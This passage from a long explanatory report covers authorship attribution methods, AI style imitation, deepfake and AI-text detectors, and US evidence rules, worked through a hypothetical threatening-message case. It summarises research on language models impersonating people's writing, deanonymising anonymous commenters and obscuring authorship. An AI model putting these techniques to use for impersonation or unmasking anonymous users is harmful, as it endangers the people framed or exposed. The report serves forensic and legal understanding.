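Classical methods of identifying an author count features of writing that writers rarely think about. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023), a survey, traces these methods to scholars' work on who wrote old books, such as a 1964 study of the disputed *Federalist Papers*. It also describes how analysts linked a pseudonymous novel to J. K. Rowling by comparing its most common words and four-character sequences with those in her other books.

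John Burrows, an Australian literary scholar, published one of the most widely used methods, called Delta, in 2002. It works like this:

1. Collect texts by many writers and list their most common words, which are mostly words like "the" and "but."
2. Count how often each word appears per 1,000 words in the disputed text and in each candidate's samples.
3. Convert each count into a standard score, meaning the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the collection's average. This stops very common words from swamping the rest.
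4. For each candidate, average the gaps between the candidate's scores and the disputed text's scores. That average is Delta, and the candidate with the smallest Delta is the best match.

Suppose Marsh had received an anonymous two-page letter instead of a short message. The table gives invented figures for three words, with standard scores in parentheses.

| Word | Average writer | Standard deviation | Letter | Cole | Roommate |
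|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 40 | 5 | 35 (−1) | 35 (−1) | 45 (+1) |
| but | 8 | 2 | 7 (−0.5) | 6 (−1) | 9 (+0.5) |
| just | 6 | 2 | 9 (+1.5) | 10 (+2) | 5 (−0.5) |

Cole's gaps are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so his Delta is 0.33. The roommate's gaps are 2, 1 and 2, for a Delta of 1.67. The letter therefore looks much more like Cole's writing than the roommate's. A real analysis would use a hundred words or more.

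The method fails on the message Marsh received because it has only 15 words. Two of them are "the," a rate of 133 per 1,000, which is nearly 19 standard deviations above average. Nobody uses "the" that often for a whole page, so we can't infer anything about Cole from the figure.

Newer statistical methods are designed to extract more evidence from each sentence. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, describe one that checks how many nine-character sequences two texts share. Another, LambdaG, masks nouns, verbs and other words that depend on the topic. It then calculates a likelihood ratio by comparing how probable the remaining grammatical patterns are under a model of the suspect's writing and under models of other people's writing.

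### Comparing texts with a language model

Language models make the same kind of comparison without a list of words chosen in advance. Developers train a model on writing by many people to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts by the same person get more similar lists than texts by different people. An expert runs the disputed text and the known samples through the model, measures the distance between their lists, and compares that distance with a cutoff.

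Gupta and Ishihara scored their imitated product reviews with a model of this type, which its developers had trained on Reddit posts. Two genuine reviews were 0.20 apart on average when the same person wrote both and 0.37 apart when different people did, so the researchers set the cutoff at about 0.26. The two groups overlapped, so the cutoff misclassifies some pairs of genuine reviews.

Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026), in *When Writing Style Drifts*, trained an openly available Google model to predict whether one person wrote both texts in a new pair, without calculating a distance between their styles. They trained it on thousands of pairs of German texts, each labelled with the correct answer.

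### How well the methods do on posts and messages

Style comparison is much more accurate on longer texts. In *AuthBench* (2026), a multilingual test, the best method's equal error rate was 10.4 percent on the shortest texts and 4.8 percent on the longest. This is the error rate at the cutoff where a method is as likely to make a false match as to miss a true one. These figures imply that a "same author" result has a likelihood ratio of about 9 on the shortest texts and about 20 on the longest. A ratio of 9 is useful, but it is far from proof when the other evidence is weak.

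Very short texts may be nearly impossible to attribute one at a time. *Foundational Study on Authorship Attribution of Japanese Web Reviews for Actor Analysis* (2026) used reviews that were typically 50 to 60 characters long, many of them full of stock phrases, and attributed poor results to the lack of personal cues. It proposes analyzing several posts together. That would help if Marsh had forty disputed messages, but only if one person wrote them all, which may itself be in dispute.

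Accuracy also depends on the number of possible authors. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026), models were given a text and a list of possible authors but no samples of their writing. The best model was right 43.3 percent of the time with three authors and 8.0 percent with 15, barely better than guessing. Writing samples help a lot. When Wang and colleagues trained software on measurable style features in about 85 posts from each of 100 Reddit users, it named the right user for 36 percent of new posts, compared with 1 percent for random guessing. But even with posts of a few hundred words, the software was wrong nearly two-thirds of the time.

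Kiefer and colleagues tested how well programs can tell whether two texts have the same author when the texts were written in different places and at different times. They used stories, reviews and forum comments that the same people had posted on a fan fiction site. They report F1 scores, which combine false matches and missed matches into one number with a maximum of 1. Half the pairs shared an author, so a program that always answered "same author" would score 0.67. The best method scored 0.89 on pairs of reviews but only 0.78 on pairs of forum posts, and 0.77 when matching a review with a forum post.

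The score was 0.90 for reviews written within a year of each other. It fell to 0.69 for reviews nine or ten years apart, about what the program that always says "same" would get. Scores for forum posts started lower and fell less, by about 0.08. An expert examining Cole's message should therefore use samples from the same app and the same year. The message would still fall outside what the researchers tested, because they discarded every text under 50 words.

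*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could name the author of a single new Reddit comment without web access, a list of names or writing samples for comparison. The model gave the correct username for 31 percent of the comments. The figure was 69 percent for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year and 2 percent for those who had not posted there. Across these comments and the other public texts in the study, the model was right 87 percent of the time when it reported confidence of 25 percent or more.

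This is a serious threat to anonymity and could give police a good lead on who runs an anonymous account, but it is less useful as proof. The model relies on what it learned about a person during training, so it would be of little use for a private man like Cole. It also uses subject matter, not just style. When the researchers asked it about the same comments five times, it gave the same name every time for only a third of them, mostly because its wrong answers kept changing. An expert would have a hard time explaining that inconsistency in court.

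### Can a model imitate someone well enough to fool the software?

Human impostors have made mistakes that an expert can find. Zeng and Nini recount the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie in 2012 and sent emails in her name for almost three years. He copied her frequent use of semicolons, but forensic linguists saw that he used them for a different grammatical purpose.

Language models have often failed to imitate a person's writing style too. Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rewrite texts in the style of particular people whose emails, phone messages or tweets it had been shown. They used four kinds of prompt, from a single sentence to several rounds of planning, and tested the results with six verification methods. The methods mostly rejected the imitations, and the elaborate prompts worked no better than the simple one. Imitated tweets were the easiest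 to reject and emails the hardest.

Some methods rejected the AI imitations more reliably than genuine writing by other people. Zeng and Nini think this is partly because the model repeated words less often than real people do. But each disputed sample of tweets contained about 500 words and punctuation marks, so these results don't show that software could reject a single fake tweet.

Gupta and Ishihara's imitations also mostly failed. They trained software to identify whether a human or one of their six models wrote each review. The software identified more than 95 percent of the human reviews but misidentified over a quarter of those by Gemini 3 Pro, the best imitator, most often as human.

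In Wang and colleagues' tests, verification software accepted about 96 percent of the AI imitations of emails but only about one in five of the imitations of blogs. The email figure is high mostly because the software was responding to topic. The models had been given a summary of a real email, and the software then compared the imitation with that same email. When the models were given only the summary and none of the person's writing, about 85 percent of the imitations still passed. A forger who knows what someone usually writes about can therefore mislead software that doesn't separate topic from style.

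People with a large public record are more exposed to impersonation. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, given only the username and the forum, and then asked the same model who had written them. Among the 166 users whom the model both claimed to know and could recognize from real comments, it attributed at least one of its own fakes to the target for 45 percent. It never did so for the 149 users it neither claimed to know nor could recognize. Because the forger and the judge were the same model, the result doesn't show that independent software would be fooled. But the more strategic attacks by Alperin and colleagues showed that a determined forger can fool authorship software.

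### Can friends tell the difference?

Fewer researchers have tested the people who would testify, those who know the supposed author. In *IMPersona* (2025), acquaintances chatted with a model adapted to one person's messages and supplied with facts about that person's life. They mistook it for that person in 44 percent of conversations, compared with 25 percent for the best model that used only a prompt. About 500 sample messages were enough for adapted models to beat the prompted ones, and the adapted models fooled even some family members.

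In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), questioners chatted by text with a friend and with someone pretending to be that friend, then had to say which was which. When both were human, questioners answered correctly in 17 of 30 rounds (57 percent), which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Those who answered incorrectly averaged 72 percent confidence in their answer.

The researchers then built an AI impostor from an older Google model and ten years of the lead author's messages. In 7 of 10 rounds, questioners chose it over a human friend pretending to be him. It lost 13 of 20 rounds against the lead author himself. Neither result differs reliably from chance, and the AI experiment covered only one man. The rules also banned the personal questions that friends would normally use to check someone's identity.

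Wellyanto and colleagues, however, describe another team's test in which imitations built from ten years of one person's private messages fooled strangers far more often than they fooled acquaintances. After six years of working with Cole, Marsh may therefore be better than a stranger at spotting an imitation. But her certainty is not a reliable measure of her accuracy, particularly for a 15-word message.

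### What a match is worth if someone may be imitating

Suppose an expert finds that a disputed post and the suspect's known writing share several unusual habits, and that only one writer in 1,000 has this combination. If the suspect always writes this way, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.001, or 1,000, which is very strong evidence against a random person having written the post.

But the suspect claims that someone showed his posts to a model and had it write a new one. If the model reproduces his habits half the time, the probability of seeing them under this explanation is 0.5, and the ratio is 1 divided by 0.5, or 2. It would still be 2 if only one writer in a million had those habits, because the model is copying them from his posts.

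In most cases, nobody knows whether there was an imitator, so the court has to allow for the chance that there was one. The table starts from a 20 percent probability that the suspect wrote the post, based on the other evidence.

| If the suspect didn't write it, the real writer | Chance of seeing the habits | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the suspect wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| was certainly not imitating him | 0.1% | 1,000 | 99.6% |
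| had a 1 in 100 chance of using such a model | 0.6% | 167 | 98% |
| had a 1 in 10 chance of using such a model | 5.1% | 20 | 83% |
| certainly used such a model | 50% | 2 | 33% |

The answer depends far more on the chance that an imitator exists than on the rarity of the style. That chance depends on whether anyone had a motive, access to the account and enough of the suspect's writing to imitate, which is not a question for a linguist. Cole's lost tablet and a roommate with a grudge would move the case toward the bottom of the table, whereas a stranger with no reason to frame him would leave it near the top.

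The linguist can also help estimate the other number, how often a model would reproduce the habits. For long reviews, the pass rates that Gupta and Ishihara measured would put the ratio at no more than about 3 if the imitator was Gemini 3 Pro and about 40 if it was Claude Opus 4.5. For a short threat whose only distinctive feature is "loose" for "lose," the ratio falls to about 1 if the imitator knows the habit. The linguist can do better by looking for habits that appear in Cole's private writing but not in anything the supposed forger could have seen.

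### What judges have allowed

Marsh's testimony that the message sounds like Cole has to meet only the reasonable juror test, but an expert who measured the resemblance faces a stricter test under Rule 702. The party calling her must show that her testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether a method has been tested and peer reviewed, its error rate, the standards for using it, and its acceptance in the field. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) required judges to check the reliability of technical experts as well as scientific ones.

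Courts may more readily admit testimony from the witness with the less reliable method, which is a little odd given how friends did in Wellyanto's game.

According to Selznick's law review article *Forensic Linguistics* (2025), courts have ruled inconsistently on authorship experts. An older example is *United States v. Clifford*, a prosecution over threatening mail. The trial judge excluded the stylistic comparison in 1982, but the Third Circuit reversed the next year, reasoning that jurors could compare the writings themselves.

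In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), a federal judge in New Jersey let James Fitzgerald, an FBI agent, testify about similarities between threatening letters and the defendant's known writing. The judge did not let him say that the defendant wrote the letters, partly because his method had no known error rate. This approach has been influential. Illinois used a different test for expert evidence but reached a similar result in *People v. Coleman*, where a linguist told the jury about similarities between a murder defendant's writing and threats sent to his family. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2014.

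This compromise is less cautious than it looks, because jurors hear that both texts contain the same misspelling and the same odd apostrophe, but not how many other people write that way. They have to guess how rare these habits are, and they may well overestimate it. An expert who gives a likelihood ratio and is honest about its limits would be more useful than one who only lists resemblances.

Selznick distinguishes computational linguists, who report the error rates of their tests, from stylistic experts, who rely on trained observation and sometimes check how rare a feature is in a large collection of texts. Selznick would apply the *Daubert* factors to the computational experts and the more flexible approach of *Kumho Tire* to the stylistic ones. That would suit the way each group works, but it would require less proof from the stylistic experts, who have done less to measure their accuracy.

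*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) argues more firmly that authorship methods need empirical validation and clear error rates to remain admissible. Those error rates must also be measured under conditions like those of the case. *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis* calls for validating the procedure used for each type of case question. For Cole, that means testing with a 15-word message, samples from the same app, and a rival who may have used a language model. No test described here closely matches those conditions, so an expert who quoted a 5 percent error rate from long documents would mislead the jury.

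### When the real author used AI

When people draft their own posts with AI, the posts may no longer match their earlier writing. A guilty defendant could then cite the mismatch as evidence of innocence, and an honest person could have trouble proving that she wrote a real message.

Editing an AI draft doesn't necessarily restore the writer's own style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people who revised AI drafts for this purpose were satisfied that the results represented them, yet the texts stayed stylistically close to machine writing. Deliberate disguise can also hide who wrote a text, though unevenly. *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* (2025) found that asking a model to hide the author's identity made verification much less accurate for some writers and only slightly less for others. When Desai and colleagues had a model reword Reddit comments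 for the same purpose, Opus 5.5 named the author of 10 percent of them, down from 17 percent before the rewording.

Kiefer and colleagues found no general drop in accuracy on texts from 2023 to 2025. But they didn't know which texts involved AI, and they note that fan fiction writers tend to dislike AI, so the result may not carry over to people who use a chatbot for everyday messages. They also cite a 2024 study suggesting that AI assistance makes people's writing more alike, which would increase false matches. Cole and his roommate might write alike because they use the same chatbot.

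Courts should therefore treat a mismatch as carefully as a match. Suppose software fails to match 5 percent of the messages that Cole types himself and 95 percent of those that other people write. A mismatch is then 19 times as likely if someone else wrote the message. Now suppose Cole drafts 40 percent of his messages with a chatbot, and the software fails to match 90 percent of those. It then fails to match 39 percent of all his messages, so a mismatch is only about 2.4 times as likely if someone else wrote the message.

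An expert can reduce this problem by collecting recent samples of Cole's writing, including any he wrote with AI, and by asking which program he used. His chat history may be more useful than the samples. If it contains a request for a threat to Marsh and a draft that matches what she received, the expert doesn't need to analyze his writing style.

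## Can experts or software tell that a message or recording is fake?

If nobody finds such a draft, Ray Cole's lawyer can try a quicker test and paste the threat into a detector, software that estimates from the content alone whether AI produced it. A result of "92 percent AI" would not answer the question at trial, which is who sent the message, because it concerns only how somebody made it.

### Made with AI, or falsely attributed?

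Cole could have asked a chatbot to write the threat and then sent it himself, which would make him as guilty as if he had typed it. His roommate could have typed it without AI. Genuine recordings can also involve AI. Phones use it to strip background noise from calls, and people who are losing their speech sometimes talk through a clone of their own voice. And someone can misrepresent a speaker without AI by splicing real sentences together in a new order.

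So even a perfect detector might give the jury little useful evidence. Say Cole drafts 40 percent of his messages with a chatbot and an impostor would use one 50 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio for AI involvement is then 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8, so a finding that AI was involved barely helps him. If he drafts only 2 percent of his messages that way, the ratio is 0.04, and the finding is strong evidence that someone else wrote the threat. The difference comes entirely from Cole's habits, which no detector measures.

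A cloned voice note would usually help him more, because few people send clones of themselves. (A calculating sender might do it anyway, to have an excuse ready.)

### How accurate is the software?

OpenAI released a text detector in January 2023 and withdrew it six months later because it was not accurate enough. It identified 26 percent of AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human-written ones. OpenAI also warned that it was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, and the threat to Nina Marsh has fewer than 80.

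Other early detectors were more likely to mistake some groups' writing for AI. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven of them on essays written by non-native speakers for an English exam. On average, the detectors labelled 61 percent of these essays as AI-written, but they mislabelled few essays by American eighth graders. Many detectors at the time treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use more predictable words.

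The best commercial detectors have improved a great deal. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago reported in 2025 that Pangram almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, even in passages of under 50 words, while an open-source detector did far worse. That is good evidence that text detection can work. But they tested passages such as reviews, news articles and résumés, not a threat that a roommate had a model write from a folder of Cole's messages.

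Voice detectors have done badly outside the laboratory. In 2022, Nicolas Müller and colleagues collected real and fake recordings of public figures from the internet and found that detectors with good scores on the standard test made up to about ten times as many errors on these recordings. Nuria Chandra and colleagues ran a similar test with fakes that circulated in 2024. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item, so 50 percent is guessing. Openly available audio detectors scored 48 percent lower than on earlier tests, a drop that would reduce a nearly perfect score to about 50 percent. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

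The drop happens because a detector learns the traces that certain voice generators leave in its training recordings, and newer generators leave different ones. Messaging apps also compress audio, which can erase faint traces, and a forger can hide them under added noise, as somebody did with the Eiswert recording. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Deepfakes in Courtrooms* adds that a tool may give different results when run twice on the same content, and advises courts not to rely on software alone.

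General chatbots are a worse choice, though a busy police officer might ask one. In January 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested three chatbots on videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, after removing the visible mark that Sora adds. Google's Gemini failed to identify the videos as AI-made 78 percent of the time, xAI's Grok 95 percent, and OpenAI's own ChatGPT more than 90 percent. All three did much better when the mark was still there, which suggests that they were mostly relying on it.

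### How accurate are people?

In 2023 Kimberly Mai and colleagues found that listeners recognized artificial speech 73 percent of the time. In the later experiment in *Scientific Reports*, listeners recognized cloned voices about 60 percent of the time. The tests differed, so the two numbers don't measure a trend precisely, but newer results are no better.

In the most relevant test for courts, 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, sorted 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages into authentic and AI-generated, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). Overall they did slightly worse than chance, scoring at chance on images and audio and below it on video and text. Legal training didn't help, and people were most confident about the kind of item they judged least accurately.

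Participants tended to accept fake audio as real and to dismiss real text as fake. If jurors make the same errors, a fake voice note would be more dangerous to an innocent Cole than a fake text, and a guilty Cole could more easily disown a real text than a real voice note. Jurors may do better than these participants, though, because they also hear where an item came from, which the participants weren't told.

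Using chatbots often for writing does seem to help people recognize AI-written text. Jenna Russell and colleagues (2025) asked people with this experience to judge whether 300 articles were written by a human or by AI. The majority vote of the five best judges was wrong about only one. Articles are far longer than a threatening message, and most witnesses and jurors have had no such practice. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that nobody can tell.

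Besides listening to a recording, a forensic analyst can look for breaks in the background sound, check whether the echo fits the room, and see whether the file has the structure normally produced by the phone said to have made it. The two analysts in the Eiswert case described the forger's method differently. But the police needed to know whether the clip was a plain recording of one conversation, and both findings meant that it was not.

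### What a flag is worth when fakes are rare

The effect of a 5 percent error rate depends on the base rate, which is the share of tested items that are fake.

Suppose a court system runs 1,000 recordings, 20 of them fake, through a detector that catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine recordings. The detector flags 18 of the fakes and 49 of the 980 genuine recordings. Of the 67 flagged recordings, 49 are genuine, or 73 percent.

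The table repeats the calculation for other base rates, and for a weaker detector that catches 60 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 30 percent of genuine recordings. The weaker detector's figures are also invented, but a detector could easily perform that badly on audio unlike its training data.

| Fakes per 1,000 recordings | Share of flagged items that are genuine, good detector | Share of flagged items that are genuine, weak detector |
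|---|---|---|
| 20 | 73% | 96% |
| 100 | 33% | 82% |
| 500 | 5% | 33% |

The right row depends on why someone tested the recording. Routine screening of every exhibit belongs in the top row or above it, since Starling Lab finds that very few deepfakes have reached court. A recording from an accuser with a motive, a missing original and a history of using cloning software might belong in the bottom row. The good detector's likelihood ratio is 18 in every row, and an expert can honestly report that figure if she has measured it on similar recordings. Turning it into "95 percent likely to be fake" requires assuming a base rate, which is for the jury to judge from the other evidence.

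A clean result adds little assurance when fakes are rare. In the first example, only 2 of the 933 recordings that pass are fake, but nearly all the recordings were genuine to begin with.

### What the specialists told the rules committee

*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (AI 100-4), a 2024 report from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reviewed detection tools, watermarks (hidden signals that mark AI output) and signed records of a file's origin. It found that no single technique was enough. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had called for the report. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but NIST has continued to test detectors. The outlook for detection has since worsened. In July 2026, forensics specialist Hany Farid told a radio program that deepfakes now get past tools he built himself, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in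 spotting deepfakes* (2026).

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held a panel on deepfakes on October 15, 2026. According to Brinsa, one speaker was Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, who told the committee that AI images are still getting better and that she doubts scientists will ever be able to detect them. Watermarks don't offer a single test for all content, she said, because every company has a separate system, and she expects those systems to get better without ever being fully dependable. Devin Norder, a director of product management at Meta, said people cannot tell the output of recent models from authentic media, and that this output takes little time or money to make.

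Both speakers work on labelling systems for AI content, which look more valuable if detection is hopeless. But neither company gains from admitting that its products can fool a court, and Farid's remark is consistent with theirs. Norder's claim about people fits the experiments. Anderson's claim is a forecast, and the 2025 results show that detection can recover for a while, at least for text.

The panel also included Farid, V.S. Subrahmanian of Northwestern University, James Horan of NIST, a forensic expert witness, and a litigation support specialist from the federal defender system. Press coverage focused mostly on the two companies.

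### How one judge caught a fake witness

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, the California housing case, a judge recognized the fakes without using a detector. In March 2025, Ariel and Maridol Mendones, who had no lawyer, asked the court to decide the case in their favor without a trial. Their exhibits included videos in which a witness named Geri Haas appeared to support them.

Judge Victoria Kolakowski could compare the two suspect videos of Haas with a third that seemed to show a real interaction, according to EDRM, an organization for lawyers who handle electronic evidence. In the suspect videos, Haas's face hardly changed and the footage looped. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* quotes the judge describing a speaker who was monotone, did not pause where a person would, chose odd words and seemed "generally robotic." The mouth also did not match the words.

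At a hearing on June 12, Maridol Mendones said some witnesses in the suspect exhibits had died or were unreachable. That made Kolakowski more suspicious, and on July 11 she ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions under oath and explain why she should not end the case.

Mendones tried to shift the blame for one video to Haas. The video's metadata, the information stored in the file about how it was made, listed an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5 as the camera. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes the judge's response that Apple's own AI features arrived only with iOS 18 and required an iPhone 15 Pro or Pro Max. The older phone therefore could not have used those features to make the fake.

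This refuted the excuse, but it would be weak proof of fabrication in another case, because a forger can generate a video on a website and then write any phone's details into the file. The video would have been fake even if the metadata had named a newer phone. The comparison with the real footage and the missing witnesses were better evidence.

On September 9 Kolakowski dismissed the lawsuit permanently. According to PilieroMazza's *Artificial Intelligence or Artificial Interference*, she thought a fine too light and a referral for criminal prosecution too severe. The plaintiffs asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had not proved that AI made the video, and she refused on November 6 (the date is from Briefly's *Judge Horrified as Lawyers Submit Evidence in Court That Was Faked*). Neither their objection nor the website's percentage addresses the actual wrong, which was offering testimony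 that a witness never gave, whatever software produced it.

Austin's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* lists nine exhibits that Judge Kolakowski suspected. The plaintiffs' evidence also included screenshots of messages, according to the law firm DDG. Kolakowski acknowledged that the court could not verify the plaintiffs' statements or run a forensic analysis of the suspect exhibits. She would have had little chance with the screenshots alone, because a fake message bubble can be perfect and has no face or voice to examine. Heaton and colleagues attribute her success in recognizing the fake videos to the forger's obsolete technology.

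### How another judge accepted a voice

The ruling in *Burnley v. Valentin*, the Virginia case about a recording that Burnley called an AI clone of his voice, came six months later. Burnley had settled a harassment case against his neighbors and the police, and the other side was asking the court to enforce the settlement. Magistrate Judge Mark Colombell found the recording authentic and not materially altered. He relied on evidence that included two sworn declarations (eDiscovery Today, *Audio Recording is Authentic, Rules Court, Rejecting Deepfake Claims*, 2026) and on identification by someone who knew Burnley's voice.

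The result may well be right. People who regret a settlement have a reason to deny having agreed to it, and a sworn account of how someone made a recording is real evidence. A witness's identification of the voice adds much less. Lawfare describes how a man named Schildhorn believed a cloned voice was his son calling from jail, and was preparing to send money when his real son phoned. A witness who can replay a recording calmly may do better than Schildhorn, who was frightened and in a hurry, but few people know a voice as well as a parent knows their child's.

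Courts accept such testimony because Rule 901(b)(5) expressly allows it. In *United States v. Khalilian*, the defense argued that a recording of threats might be a deepfake, and prosecutors proposed calling a witness who knew the defendant's voice. "That's probably enough to get it in," the judge replied. Mitchell, then a law student, cites the exchange as a sign that the current rules are out of date. In a case like Burnley's, phone company records showing that the call took place, the original file, and the device that recorded it would all be better evidence than a witness's recognition of the voice.

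### When may a jury hear a detector's score?

Evidence about whether a message or recording is fake usually comes from an expert who satisfies Rule 702. If she relies on detection software, she needs its error rates on material like the disputed item. Tests on clean studio speech don't show that the software works on a ten-second voice note that two apps have compressed. She should also be able to say which generators' output the developers trained it on, how often it flags genuine recordings as fake, and whether it gives the same recording the same score each time.

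Judges can consider more evidence when they decide a preliminary question themselves, because under Rule 104(a) the only evidence rules that bind them are those on privilege. A court that follows *Brinson* must find it more likely than not that Cole wrote "The tires were me," and in deciding that, it could consider a score that the jury will never hear. It should give that score no more weight than the error rates justify.

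The rules are less clear if nobody calls an expert. A police officer might upload the voice note to a website and tell the jury that it returned "97 percent human." The Advisory Committee drafted Rule 707 for evidence of this kind. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reproduces the version published for comment in August 2025. Under that draft, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert had to meet Rule 702's requirements if Rule 702 would govern the same conclusion from a human witness. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments.

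Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 drew more than 70 written comments and testimony at two hearings, and opinion was divided. A witness in the U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) had searched the case law and found nobody trying to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association responded that AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. Their argument is stronger, because a search of published opinions misses every case in which the defense didn't object or the defendant pleaded guilty. The American College of Trial Lawyers also endorsed the rule. Its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* explains that the rule would stop parties from using AI to avoid the scrutiny that human experts face.

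Opponents of the proposed federal evidence rule on AI included the Washington Legal Foundation, a business-oriented legal group. In *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), it argued that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence rather than keep it out. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, but they disagreed about whether a party should ever be able to offer AI output without an expert.

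The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) responded in May with a new draft that instead covers "artificial intelligence," including systems that make predictions, so it would plainly apply to a detector. The party offering the output must show that it will help the jury and that it passes the same tests of facts and method that Rule 702 sets for experts. The party must also give notice and would ordinarily have to provide an expert, though in exceptional circumstances other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough. In a note to the draft, the committee tells judges to ask whether anyone has validated the system in conditions like those of the case, whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether the other side can get access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result unless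 an expert can show a low error rate in another way.

The rule would keep the officer's "97 percent human" from the jury, but it would also exclude the "92 percent AI" from Cole's lawyer unless Cole could pay for an expert. That would disadvantage poor defendants, but it is still better than admitting both numbers, because jurors would have no way to know that either one was close to worthless on a 15-word message.

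The committee put off deciding whether to send the new draft out for comment so it could hear from technology experts at a fall meeting. It did the same with draft Rule 901(c), its separate proposal on deepfakes. Before that meeting, LCJ, a group that represents civil defendants, asked in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether a jury can properly test AI output that a judge has admitted if there is no expert to cross-examine. The committee raises the same concern in its own note and suggests that judges warn jurors that machines make mistakes. The October panel does not seem to have sped things up. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules.

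Judges can exclude the officer's printout without a new rule. Rule 701 bars witnesses who are not testifying as experts from giving opinions based on technical or other specialized knowledge, and a detector's percentage has no value as evidence without such knowledge. Cole's lawyer would have to object, but she can hardly do so if she plans to show the jury her own printout.

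## What can signed provenance records prove?

A camera or program can attach a provenance record when it makes or edits a file, listing the file's origin and any changes. A detector, by contrast, has to guess the origin from the file's contents. Photos and videos have carried similar records for decades, but anyone can rewrite them, which is why the phone model listed in the *Mendones* video proved little. Newer records carry a digital signature that reveals later changes.

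### How a digital signature works

The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that she keeps secret and a public key that she publishes. To sign a file, her software computes the file's hash value and uses the private key to turn that value into a signature. Anyone can use the public key to check whether the signature matches the file. If someone has changed even one pixel or comma since the signing, the hash is different and the check fails. Without the private key, nobody should be able to make a signature that passes.

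Checking a signature doesn't by itself reveal who owns the key. People rely on a certificate for that, which is a statement signed by an organization called a certificate authority, saying that a public key belongs to a particular bank or camera, for example. Web browsers use the same system to confirm that a banking site belongs to the bank. If a thief gets the private key, the authority can revoke the certificate, but this helps only if the people checking signatures find out.

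### One photograph, from the phone to the courtroom

Suppose Nina Marsh's neighbor photographed a man crouching by her car on the night someone slashed the tires. The man looks like Ray Cole, and Cole says AI made the picture. The neighbor's phone is a Google Pixel 10 Pro, which signs photographs using Content Credentials, the main industry standard for provenance records. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes the standard. It works like this:

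1. The phone captures the scene and saves an image.
2. Its software writes a list of assertions, which are statements about the file, such as the time and the type of camera. In a paper answering common questions, C2PA (2025) explains that every record needs at least two: one listing actions such as "created" or "edited," and one containing a hash that ties the record to the image.
3. The software gathers the assertions into a claim and signs it with the phone's private key. It can also add a time stamp, a signed statement from an outside service that the file existed at a given moment.
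4. The neighbor crops the picture. The old signature no longer fits, because even routine edits change the hash, as Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* points out. If his editing program supports the standard, it signs a new record that lists the crop and names the original photograph as the "parent."
5. Before trial, an examiner opens the file in a validator. This software recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and looks for the certificate's issuer on a trust list of approved authorities.

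A valid result proves that a particular key signed this file and that the protected parts have not changed since. If Cole claimed that the neighbor had typed a prompt into an image generator and saved the result, this would be a good answer.

The signature would do less to rule out other explanations. The neighbor could have generated the picture and photographed the screen, and his phone would have signed that photograph like any other. C2PA states that its records carry no judgment about whether the information in them is true. The signature also doesn't show who took the picture, because the key belongs to the phone. C2PA's trust model allows the signer to be a device, a service or someone anonymous. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* describes an optional extra signature that ties a named person to a file, but a roommate who can unlock that person's phone might be able to add it.

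A valid record can also make a real picture look fake. The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) calls this a reversal attack. Cole could use an AI editor to change a few pixels in the neighbor's genuine photograph and then circulate the result. Its record would correctly list an AI edit, but people who saw only an "AI" label might dismiss the whole picture. An examiner should therefore look at the edit history and ask for the original.

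### The camera that signed a picture it never took

A record is only as reliable as the device that signs it. On August 27, 2025, Nikon released an update that added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera. Eight days later, Nikon confirmed a flaw that photographer Adam Horshack had found.

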